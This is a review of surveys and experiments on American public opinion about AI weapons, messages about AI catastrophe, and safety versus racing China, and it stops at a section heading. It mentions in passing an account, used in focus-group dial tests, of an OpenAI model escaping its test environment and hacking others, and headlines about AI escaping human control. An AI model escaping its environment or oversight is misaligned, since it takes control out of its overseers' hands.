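In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit organisation, 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it, Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. When asked to consider other nations developing the weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% opposed. Strong support rose by 13 points to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, which gives the sample as 3,128 adults. The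 Axios headline names China, but Vigers and Lall refer to "other nations".

The 14-point rise apparently compares the same people's answers to two questions, the second of which added the condition that others act first. It is almost certainly not a treatment effect, because Vigers and Lall describe a single sample and mention no random assignment.

In August 2018, Brookings asked 2,000 adult internet users whether AI technologies should be developed for warfare. The next question was the same but added "if we know adversaries already are developing them".

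| Survey | Support | Oppose | Support if others are building | Oppose if others are building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, 2018 (AI for warfare) | 30% | 39% | 45% | 25% |
| Gallup and SCSP, 2025 (autonomous weapons) | 39% | 48% | 53% | 32% |

A conditional question, which repeats an earlier question with one new detail, can exaggerate that detail's effect because people can guess that it is supposed to matter. It can also understate the effect if people try to look consistent. And people may be poor judges of how they would react to real news about a foreign weapon. An experiment avoids these problems because each person sees only one version of the question.

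The second question may also have told many respondents nothing new. In the Gallup survey, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Many of those who first opposed American weapons must already have expected other countries to have similar ones. For them the second question was mostly a reminder, or perhaps an acceptable reason to say yes. The same could be true of the statements in a proper experiment, so an effect of "rival information" doesn't necessarily mean that participants learned anything.

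The answers offer some evidence on the dispute between Horowitz and Carpenter. Opposition fell by about a third in each survey, from 39% to 25% and from 48% to 32%. Most opponents therefore remained opposed even when the question assumed that other countries were building the weapons, so it is an exaggeration to say that moral qualms go away. But some firm opponents also changed their answers. In the Brookings survey, the share answering "definitely no" fell from 27% to 16%, while "possibly no" fell only from 11% to 9% and the undecided share barely changed. Some firm opponents may have moved only to "possibly no", replacing others who moved from there to "yes". Even so, at least one in ten respondents gave a "definitely no" that depended on what other countries did.

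### Military spending and economic sacrifice

Many people find autonomous weapons repugnant, so reactions to news of them may not carry over to less controversial foreign capabilities. *Attention beyond the battlefield* (Kostyuk and Shandler, 2025) used a survey experiment to test how much US military spending Americans want when other countries build up their general military, cyber or nuclear forces in peacetime. Voters paid particular attention to foreign cyber build-ups. Some weighed the developments rationally, while others relied on mental shortcuts.

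The cyber result may be the closest of these to AI, because cyber weapons are software and outsiders can't count them as they count missiles or ships. Ordinary people can also imagine a cyberattack on their bank or electricity supply. If Americans respond strongly to foreign capabilities they can't see, they may respond to foreign AI in the same way. But people who want more military spending don't necessarily want more AI, and the experiment didn't test support for cooperation.

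Respondents also give up nothing when they support a weapon in a survey. Singer's Oxford doctoral dissertation, *Public Opinion and National Security* (2024), looked at whether people will accept economic costs. It included a survey experiment in Taiwan, where many people hope that the world's dependence on Taiwanese computer chips will deter an attack (the "Silicon Shield"). Singer concludes that people "double-down" in their willingness to bear economic costs when they face technological competition from an adversary.

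That is stronger evidence of commitment than agreement with a statement about weapons, but Taiwan is an extreme case. China claims the island, and chips are central to Taiwan's economy. Taiwanese who accept sacrifices to protect an existing advantage are in a different position from Americans deciding whether to speed up a technology that worries many of them.

In another study, Singer found that people in the United Kingdom preferred to buy technology from friendly countries, which he calls friendshoring. This makes it more striking that news of an ally's weapons also raised support in the American experiment. In Israel, he found that people responded hawkishly to threats even when the Iron Dome missile-defence system protected them from most of the physical harm, so fear of being hurt is evidently not the only reason people want a forceful response.

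### What weapons results can say about AI in general

Telling people about a rival is likely to have a smaller effect on their views of AI in general than on their views of AI weapons. The first reason is that fewer people would be learning something new. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 85% of respondents in the same Gallup survey agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way. Telling them that China is building AI adds almost nothing to what they already believe. A more specific claim, such as that a Chinese system has overtaken every American one, might still surprise them.

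Support for a US lead in AI also has less room to grow than support for autonomous weapons did. Only 39% supported autonomous weapons before the question mentioned other countries, but 79% already thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than anyone else. A message could still affect how fast people want AI developed or what they would give up for a lead, but the weapons studies didn't measure either.

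The weapons experiment presented allies as countries that were already building AI weapons, while Gallup asked about them as possible partners. When asked how the United States should advance its AI technology, 42% of respondents preferred working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of close allies, and only 14% alone. News that Britain or Japan had made a breakthrough in civilian AI might therefore increase support for joint projects more than support for racing.

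The finding about limits is the most likely to carry over from weapons to AI more broadly, because an agreement on AI could bind a rival just as a weapons treaty would. It also fits Zhang and Dafoe's finding that support for military investment and support for cooperation with China were almost unrelated. But people already know of bans on chemical and biological weapons, and they may find it harder to imagine inspectors checking a data centre. If they doubt that anyone could enforce limits on AI, news of a rival's progress might reduce their support for limits more than it would for a weapons ban.

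Nearly all of these experiments also had only American participants. They often described strikes on terrorists, and *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* points out that this may inflate approval.

The two technologies also endanger different people. An autonomous weapon that works as intended mainly harms the enemy, so a rival's programme is a fairly good reason to want one. It is a much weaker reason to rush to build an AI system that its own makers might not be able to control.

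## Experiments that present AI as a catastrophic danger

Reading that AI could cause a catastrophe makes people more worried about one. Researchers have found this repeatedly, most convincingly in experiments with more than 10,000 participants. They know much less about whether the extra worry changes what people want their government to do, because few have asked, and those who did mostly asked about regulation at home rather than agreements with other countries.

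People who worry about AI can disagree about what to do. Some, like Leopold Aschenbrenner, want their own side to build AI faster. Others may want a treaty or a domestic licensing law, or may support no policy because they doubt that any government could stop the technology. So a study that finds a rise in concern doesn't show which of these policies, if any, gained support.

### Headlines about extinction

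*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) reports the largest experiments on such messages. The experiments tested the common complaint that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

Three preregistered experiments randomly assigned people to see five headlines with short opening texts, or to a control group that saw none. One group's headlines were about existential risks, meaning that AI could escape human control and destroy humanity. Other groups saw headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. The experiments covered 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans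 and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines. An asterisk marks an estimate that stayed significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| Belief about AI | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| It can cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
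| It can cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| It can cause immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a big impact | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines clearly strengthened the belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but not by much. On the five-point scale, the rise was 6% to 7% of the distance from the lowest answer to the highest. On the ten-point scale it was only about 3%, and it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Hoes and Gilardi needed that correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four of those would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

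The experiments found no consistent sign that existential-risk headlines distracted people from AI's immediate harms. In May, people who had seen the headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction. In the larger June experiment, the estimate was 0.11 points higher.

Even after reading about extinction, people thought AI was more capable of causing everyday harms than existential ones. This may affect support for cooperation, because people who worry mainly about biased software and lost jobs will probably look first to domestic law. Dealing with those problems doesn't require an agreement with China.

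Hoes and Gilardi also asked whether people would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, and in May they added questions about support for AI governance and policies. They left these questions out of the June experiment, and the article's main text, which concentrates on distraction, gives no results for them. None of the 19 outcomes they list mentions a treaty or a rival country.

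If these headlines work only by raising concern, their effect on policy support is probably small. It would be roughly

$$\text{effect on policy support} = b \times d$$

where *d* is the rise in concern and *b* is the change in policy support that follows from a rise in concern of one standard deviation, with both effects also in standard deviations. If answers on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.1, the February rise of 0.28 points gives a *d* of about 0.25. Suppose *b* is 0.3. Policy support then rises by 0.075 standard deviations, and a study would need about 2,800 people in each group to detect that reliably. Dividing 3,000 participants into four equal groups gives 750 each. Researchers could therefore find a clear rise in concern and no visible change in policy support even if the headlines had changed both.

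### Fear, hope and support for a pause

A message can also change support for a policy in ways other than raising concern, for example by persuading people that the policy would succeed. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna's Oxford master's dissertation, found signs of this in an experiment on 1,200 Americans ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Three groups each read an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misuse it or because it gets out of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. A fourth group was the control.

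The fear article raised risk perceptions most. It cut the share of people who called the existential risk "extremely low" to a third of the control group's share and raised the share who called it "extremely high" from 2% to 9%.

The article that frightened people most had no visible advantage in raising support for regulation. Johanna asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support compared with the control group, and the hope article had the highest average, but the differences between the articles were not significant. With about 300 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more, so it can't rank the articles. In Johanna's analysis, the hope article raised support at least partly because readers found it more credible and thought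 regulation would work.

The fear article did best on the question closest to racing, which was whether people supported a six-month pause on some AI development. The question's wording came from a 2023 poll. People who felt more fear were more likely to favour a pause, and people who felt more hope were less likely to. These links are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because the feelings were not randomly assigned. Someone who already wanted a pause may have reported more fear for that reason.

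Johanna warns that the work has too many tests and too few firm hypotheses. A commenter pointed out that with only one article per emotion, a feature of the article other than its emotion could have produced the effect. The work is still decent evidence that a text about AI catastrophe can raise support for domestic restrictions. It is weaker evidence about cooperation, because a person might accept a pause for American companies only if Chinese companies paused too, or might want one regardless of what China does.

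The finding about hope may matter for treaties. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents put the chance that the United States and China would cooperate below 50% for each of five AI problems. If people back policies that they expect to work, explaining how inspectors could verify an agreement might raise support more than describing the danger again, but nobody seems to have tested this.

An earlier experiment by Brewer and Wilson measured opinions on developing, funding and banning AI, which are closer to support for racing. In a nationally representative online survey, people who read a text presenting AI as social progress were more supportive than people who read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. Because this comparison is between two opposed messages, the Pandora's box text may have lowered support, or the progress text may have raised it. Pictures of menacing film robots had no effect on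 their own.

Correlations from a much larger survey suggest that concern about AI is more closely tied to support for caution than to support for international rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) had 14,239 people in seven countries choose between pairs of proposed AI rules whose features varied at random. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety before innovation than one that did the reverse. The preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as large. People who saw AI as riskier put more weight on safety. The preference for international rules was stronger instead among people who were generally more willing to solve global problems jointly, even if that meant giving up some national sovereignty.

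Lundgren and Tallberg didn't vary how dangerous AI sounded, so these correlations can't show what effect a message about danger would have. They found that the preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing. People may want joint rules mainly when they picture a danger that crosses borders, and a text about AI catastrophe in general may not make them picture one.

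### Which messages get people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want more public pressure for AI safety measures, concluded in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about existential risk are a poor way to create it. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find which were most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

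Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups of respondents, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages but can't show whether any of them works. Respondents pick the most and least compelling message in each set, so some theme has to come last, even if all 18 messages would make people far more willing to act. There was also no control group, and nobody checked whether respondents later signed anything or contacted anyone.

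When a theme has only three messages, the wording of one can also lower the result for the whole theme. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that mental health did poorly mostly because of one odd message about AI as a therapist. They attribute the failure of the existential risk theme to people avoiding thoughts of death, having a poor grasp of exponential growth and lacking any personal experience to relate the risk to. These explanations are plausible, but the test could not distinguish between them.

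Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so describing a catastrophe did not necessarily make a message fail. The danger is familiar, and Trippenbach and colleagues think the messages appealed to security-minded people. Such people might respond to warnings of AI catastrophe by wanting stronger national defences.

Being ready to act on AI is different from supporting a treaty. A worker may write to Congress to demand protection from automation and have no opinion about China, while a firm supporter of a treaty may never contact a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns about everyday harms would make AI a more important political issue and so create demand for measures against the larger risks. They may be right, but they tested only which messages people find compelling.

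Focus groups also favored starting with everyday harms. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious ran dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present harms such as job losses, then giving an account of an OpenAI model escaping its test environment and hacking others, and ending with catastrophe. Engagious says this argument for safety guardrails works with both conservatives and liberals. If so, existential risk may be useful at the end of an argument even if it is a weak way to start one, and a ranking of separate messages would miss this.

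### A talk at Harvard, and other before-and-after studies

Some researchers give everyone the same message and compare their answers before and after. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, and Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments.

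About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys with answers the researchers could match. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate and six lowered it.

Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they can't say how much of the rise came from the arguments. They acknowledge that people who have just listened to an author may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Some people may also have thought harder about the question the second time. Forty people answered only before the talk, and if sceptics were more likely to leave early, the matched sample overrepresents people open to persuasion. Polling a comparison group before and after an unrelated talk would at least show how much answers change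 when people are asked twice.

Nine of the 15 listeners who knew little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This fits with the arguments having some effect, since newcomers had the most to learn, but newcomers may also be more inclined to defer to a speaker.

For one part of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) also compared the views of 97 Americans before and after giving them articles about severe risks from AI, some of which compared its power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, participants thought AI was worse for society than they had before and were less confident that testing could make it safe. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more worried about humans losing control of AI.

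The before-and-after change is convincing for society, because participants answered the same question twice. It is less convincing for testing, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after, in the same order for everyone, and the later questions may themselves have led to more pessimistic answers. They also randomly assigned 718 other people, who got the same change of questions, to read neutral articles about AI. Comparing the two groups would solve this problem, and the data are public.

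Losing faith in testing could make people more or less supportive of cooperation. People who think tests can't make AI safe may want governments to agree on a halt. They may also see little point in an agreement on common safety tests, which is one of the easier things for rival governments to negotiate.

Other studies of this type have measured only concern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about AI harms. Every story raised concern, but the experiment had no control group. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, a study of Americans and Dutch people, also had no control group, because all participants received the same material.

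### Ceiling effects

The Harvard survey also included a question on which almost everyone agreed at the start, and opinion changed little. Kestin and Soares asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the words of a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety. Among the matched participants, 93% agreed before the talk and 96% agreed afterwards, a net change of about two people.

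This is a ceiling effect, because people who already give the top answer cannot show that a message has moved them further. The talk may have had more influence than the 3-point rise suggests, since the share who *strongly* agreed rose from 73% to 85%, or about 11 more people. A less self-selected audience would have left more room for agreement to rise. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement.

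Agreement with that statement is a poor guide to the policies a person supports anyway. Kestin and Soares note that its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These companies compete to build the most powerful AI, so a citizen who wants the country to win the race could also agree with the statement.

### The small experiments on cooperation

No large experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether a message about AI catastrophe changes support for a treaty or a US-China agreement. Johanna's experiment comes closest, with a question about a pause. The recent experiments with questions about international cooperation had about 40 participants each.

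One experiment that presented AI as a catastrophic danger involved 42 LessWrong readers. In its crisis scenario, the president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate military strike on China, and 38% of the participants who read that scenario authorised one. The table gives participants' estimates of the chance that the two countries would take each of four cooperative steps within 100 years.

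| Cooperative step | Control group | After the crisis scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to develop new biological or chemical weapons with AI | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A mutual and robust pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research in a jointly monitored international project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher after the scenario, and a combined test gave a p-value of 0.040. This is weak evidence, because the same people answered all four questions and a few optimists who happened to be in the scenario group could have raised all four estimates. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more, far larger than any in the table.

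Two other randomised experiments, with 39 and 40 Americans, measured preferences rather than forecasts. In one, participants considered whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI, and most decided that nobody should have it. In the other, they imagined being president and decided whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to cooperation. Support was already high, with average agreement that a joint international project would be better than a competitive race between 5.6 and 6.1 on a seven-point scale.

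These studies were far too small to show that the exercises don't work. With 20 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is a guess, the smallest effect that such a study could reliably detect is

$$2.8 \times 1.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{20}} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

But an average of 5.6 to 6.1 can rise by only 0.9 to 1.4 points before it reaches the scale's maximum of 7. An exercise would have had to move nearly everyone to the highest answer to produce a detectable rise. Detecting a more realistic shift of 0.2 points would require almost 900 people per group.

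The ceiling could hide only increases in support for cooperation. Average support had plenty of room to fall, so the studies might have detected a collapse, though not a moderate decline. The absence of a collapse is slight evidence against the worry that imagining a confrontation with China turns people sharply against working with it.

In the crisis scenario, 90% of conservatives authorised the strike, compared with 20% of liberals, a striking difference even in so small a sample. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in their attitudes to cooperation. People can apparently favour a joint project in general and still be willing to bomb a rival that is about to get ahead. In a milder example of this pattern, Zhang and Dafoe found almost no correlation between support for military investment and support for cooperation.

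Recruiting more people would solve only part of the problem. Agreeing that a joint project beats a race involves no tradeoff, and most people do agree, so support would have little room to rise even in a very large study that used this statement. Researchers can lower initial agreement by adding a downside to the statement, as Zhang and Dafoe did in theirs about cooperating with China. Only about half of their control group agreed with it, so a ceiling effect can't explain why the war-risk article had no clear effect on support for cooperation.

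## Polls that set AI safety against staying ahead of China

Most Americans tell pollsters that it is important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and most also say that AI is developing too fast. Advocates of faster and slower development can therefore both cite genuine polls. The results conflict less than they seem to, because many people want both a national lead and strict safety rules, and most pollsters don't ask what they would give up for either. When pollsters make people choose between caution and speed, caution usually wins, by 10 to 60 points depending on the wording.

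### The slowdown debate of autumn 2026

This choice became a political issue in September 2026, when leaders of companies building the most advanced models called for a slowdown so that government regulation could catch up, and President Trump objected that China would gain an advantage, according to the Associated Press report *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026).

The polls from that month went against Trump. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% of adults (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans) said AI was developing too fast. Only 8% said too slowly. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four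 options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

AP-NORC also asked adults what the government's priorities should be. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. A science teacher in Utah told the Associated Press she didn't accept the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

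Trump's handling of AI was unpopular too, with 31% approving and 67% disapproving. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) listed AI, tariffs and the Iran war among the issues on which Trump was at odds with voters. In a Quinnipiac University poll shortly before the midterm elections, 71% said they preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails (*Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026).

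These polls don't show whether the China argument failed, because nobody knows what the numbers would have been without it. Perhaps 70% would have said that AI was developing too fast if Trump had stayed silent. The partisan gap doesn't settle the question either, because Republicans already cared more about leading in AI in June, before the September debate. The closest to a before-and-after comparison is a Quinnipiac question on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Fifty-three percent expected more harm, little changed from March, so neither the companies' warnings nor Trump's reply seems to have changed general opinion of AI much.

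### Three types of question

Some pollsters ask only whether American leadership in AI matters. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) both report such questions.

Other poll questions cover safety or pace without mentioning China, as in the September 2026 polls above. An earlier example is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

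A trade-off question makes people choose between two goals. In the largest recent poll of this type, by the firm Change Research, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even when the question said that China might take the lead (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Two earlier polls came from sponsors with opposite leanings. The AI Policy Institute, whose 2024 poll TIME reported, advocates a more cautious path in AI development. America's New Majority Project is a conservative polling project that sorts voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority". News organisations have also asked trade-off questions (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025; Napolitan News Service, *39% Say AI is Good for America*, 2026).

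| Type | Date | Sample | Sponsor and source | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership alone | Spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | RAND | How important is it for the US to be the world leader in AI? (0–10) | 72% answered 6 or higher |
| Leadership alone | June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Pew Research Center | How important is it for the US to be "the world's leader in developing" AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat |
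| Safety or pace | Sept.–Oct. 2025 | 2,000 adults | Future of Life Institute, Bryson Gillette | Support for slow, heavily regulated development, and for an immediate pause until safety is proven | Nearly three quarters for the former, just under two thirds for the latter |
| Safety or pace | Sept. 2026 | Adults | CBS News | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it but don't stop it |
| Safety or pace | Sept. 2026 | 2,140 adults | AP-NORC, Labow | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |
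| Safety or pace | Sept. 2026 | Adults | Quinnipiac University Poll | Require independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development"? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Trade-off | June 2024 | 1,040 voters | AI Policy Institute, TIME | "Careful controlled approach", or "as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI? | 75% of each party chose careful |
| Trade-off | Undated, 2022 or later | Voters | America's New Majority Project | Limit rapid AI development or allow it? (before and after considering the threat of China) | Before: 66% limit, 19% allow. After: 50% and 33% |
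| Trade-off | Dec. 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Fox News, Balara | Careful development, or rapid "to stay ahead of countries like China"? | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| Trade-off | March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Napolitan News Service | Which is riskier, limited regulation or strict regulation that "might allow countries like China" to lead? | 43% limited, 33% strict |
| Trade-off | April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Change Research, Swartz | Stricter rules, even if the US may cede its lead to China? | Majority for stricter rules |

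### Wanting to lead without wanting to hurry

RAND asked whether Americans share the Trump administration's view that AI is a competition the country must win, and called the answer "a resounding yes". That is too strong, because its 72% figure includes everyone who answered above the midpoint of an eleven-point scale. On that scale, 56% answered 8 or higher, and only 37% gave the maximum of 10. Pew's headline figure is much lower, with 43% calling leadership extremely or very important, but it rises to 77% when people who said "somewhat" are included, so the two surveys could easily reflect the same public opinion.

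RAND also concluded that the public appears to see winning the race as a top national priority. Its respondents rated the importance of leadership without comparing it with other goals, and most goals sound important when no trade-off is mentioned. When AP-NORC asked people about several goals, competing with China came well below human control and protecting workers.

Competing with other countries also ranked low in Bryson Gillette's poll, coming sixth in a list of seven benefits. Sixty percent of respondents called it a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts, compared with 83% for curing diseases.

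Many people evidently want both a US lead in AI and safety rules. In the Gallup survey on weapons, 79% wanted the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and Gallup reports that at least 79% of each party group favoured keeping rules on safety and data security. At least 58% must therefore have wanted both. A 2025 Change Research survey also found majorities for a US lead and for stricter rules. These results fit the near-zero correlation that Zhang and Dafoe found between support for military investment and support for cooperation.

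A person can also want America to keep its lead in AI without wanting faster development. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters (*AI Toplines*, 2026), 71% said that keeping powerful AI "out of the hands of America's enemies" and maintaining a strategic advantage mattered more than giving developers freedom to innovate, while 17% said the opposite. When asked what the government should focus on, 69% preferred reviewing advanced models for safety and 19% preferred helping American companies develop AI quickly. At least 40% of the sample must have chosen both strategic advantage and safety review.

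These people's views can be consistent, because export controls can protect a lead while American companies develop AI carefully. A poll showing that voters want an advantage over China is therefore weak evidence about whether they support racing in the sense of building faster.

Believing that China is ahead doesn't always go with a stronger wish to win, either. In Pew's June survey, 36% said China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, and a third were unsure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say China was ahead (43% to 30%), but less likely to consider American leadership very important. These party differences can't show how an individual would react to news of a Chinese lead, but they make it risky to assume that people who think the United States is losing will demand that it speed up.

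### Why familiarity with AI matters for one attitude and not the other

RAND also asked people how concerned they would be if China became the world leader in AI. The answers were almost identical to those on American leadership, with 72% again choosing 6 or higher and 38% choosing 10. The two questions therefore seem to measure the same attitude.

In RAND's further analysis, people who rated themselves as more familiar with AI applications thought American leadership in AI was more important, even after controls for sex, education and age. Familiarity didn't predict how worried they were about China. RAND infers that many people value an American lead because they see opportunities in the technology, whereas their worry about a Chinese lead comes from their broader views of China.

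That reading is reasonable. If it is right, talking up AI's potential might increase the desire for American leadership without making anyone more afraid of China, while attacking the Chinese government might raise fear even among people who know little about AI. But the analysis is correlational. Enthusiasts may pay more attention to AI, call themselves familiar with it and also want their country to excel at it, in which case teaching other people about AI might not make them value leadership more. RAND's graph also shows a slight upward slope for concern about China, and establishing that the two slopes differ requires testing the difference directly.

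Self-rated familiarity is also a doubtful measure of knowledge. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current AI can do and grouped them by score. High scorers were more likely to call competition with other countries a good reason to develop expert-level AI (66%, against 57% of moderate scorers and 58% of low scorers). They were also more likely to see the possibility of losing control as a good reason not to build AI that far exceeds human abilities (77%, against 52% of low scorers).

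By contrast, 46% of people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development, more than the 39% of low scorers on the test who did. If RAND had tested knowledge, it might have found that people familiar with AI care more about leadership and also want more caution.

Worry about China may not affect behaviour much. RAND notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's app stores in January 2025, a few months before RAND's survey.

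### How naming China changes the answer

Trade-off polls are hard to compare because some offer an "unsure" option and others don't. One solution is to count only the people who picked a side. For comparison, Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a forced choice that doesn't mention China, between developing AI slowly to get it right and developing it quickly to speed breakthroughs.

| Poll | How China or other rivals come into the question | Cautious share of those who picked a side |
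|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Not mentioned | 91% |
| Balara, for Fox News, 2025 | Staying ahead of China is the reason to go fast | About 80% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 (safety review or AI opportunity) | Introduction mentions staying ahead of "foreign competitors" | 78% |
| America's New Majority Project, first answer | Not yet raised | 78% |
| Axios, 2025 | Not mentioned | 77% |
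| AI Policy Institute, 2024, in TIME (safety restrictions or outpacing China) | Outpacing China is the reason to go fast | 68% |
| America's New Majority Project, second answer | Respondents have just considered China leading | 60% |
| Napolitan News Service, 2026 | A Chinese lead is a possible result of strict rules | 57% |

The Axios and Fox results are almost the same, although only the Fox question mentioned China. The Fox question gave staying ahead as a reason for going fast, but a respondent who wanted to stay ahead could still choose the careful option if they expected the US to keep its lead anyway. Napolitan's question made that position harder to hold, because it presented a Chinese lead as something strict rules might cause.

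So mentioning China may matter less than whether the question presents losing to China as a consequence of caution. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Napolitan also used the phrase "strict government regulations", which may put people off for reasons unrelated to China, and asked which risk was bigger rather than which policy people wanted. In the 2024 question in the table, the cautious option was for the United States to use its advantage to prevent *any* country from building a powerful AI system, so a hawk who wanted to hold China back could have chosen it.

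America's New Majority Project did ask the same people the same question twice. After they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, support for limits fell by 16 points and support for rapid development rose by 14. The result has the same weaknesses as the one from Gallup's conditional question about weapons, which also showed a 14-point rise.

The conservative project's questions also named the Chinese Communist Party. Forty-three percent of respondents agreed that the party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. In Napolitan's poll, only 33% thought strict rules that might let China lead were the bigger risk. The party's name may have made the threat sound worse, since it refers to a regime rather than a country. But the questions also differ in how certain the danger is, because the project asked people to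 imagine that China had taken the lead and Napolitan said only that it might.

Some of the project's respondents saw the Chinese Communist Party as a greater risk than fast development but still didn't want to develop AI as fast as possible. They must have made up at least 10% of the sample, because only 33% of respondents wanted rapid development the second time.

### How naming a harm changes it

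Mentioning security threats can make caution sound patriotic. In the 2024 AI Policy Institute question, 75% of each party preferred a careful approach, described as withholding tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. A voter worried about foreign enemies had good reason to choose either answer, so the result can't show that voters rank safety above national strength.

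The institute's 2026 poll has a similar imbalance. In one question, 78% chose mandatory guardrails and 8% chose no regulation. The guardrails option mentioned preventing AI from helping to create bioweapons and from evading human control. The no-regulation option described who would be legally responsible but gave no argument for leaving AI unregulated, such as faster medical research or a stronger position against China. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but this question included no counterargument.

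Support for oversight was somewhat lower in the questions where the institute did quote critics: 59% for government tests focused on national security, 65% for a formal review before release and 71% for mandatory safety tests. The questions without critics covered different policies, which could also explain the gap.

On the security questions, Republicans were, unusually, more supportive than Democrats of both national-security testing (65% to 56%) and export controls on AI (72% to 61%). A national-security frame may make oversight more attractive to Republicans. Or they may have trusted the testing programme because the question described it as already being run by a Republican administration.

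### How a middle option changes it

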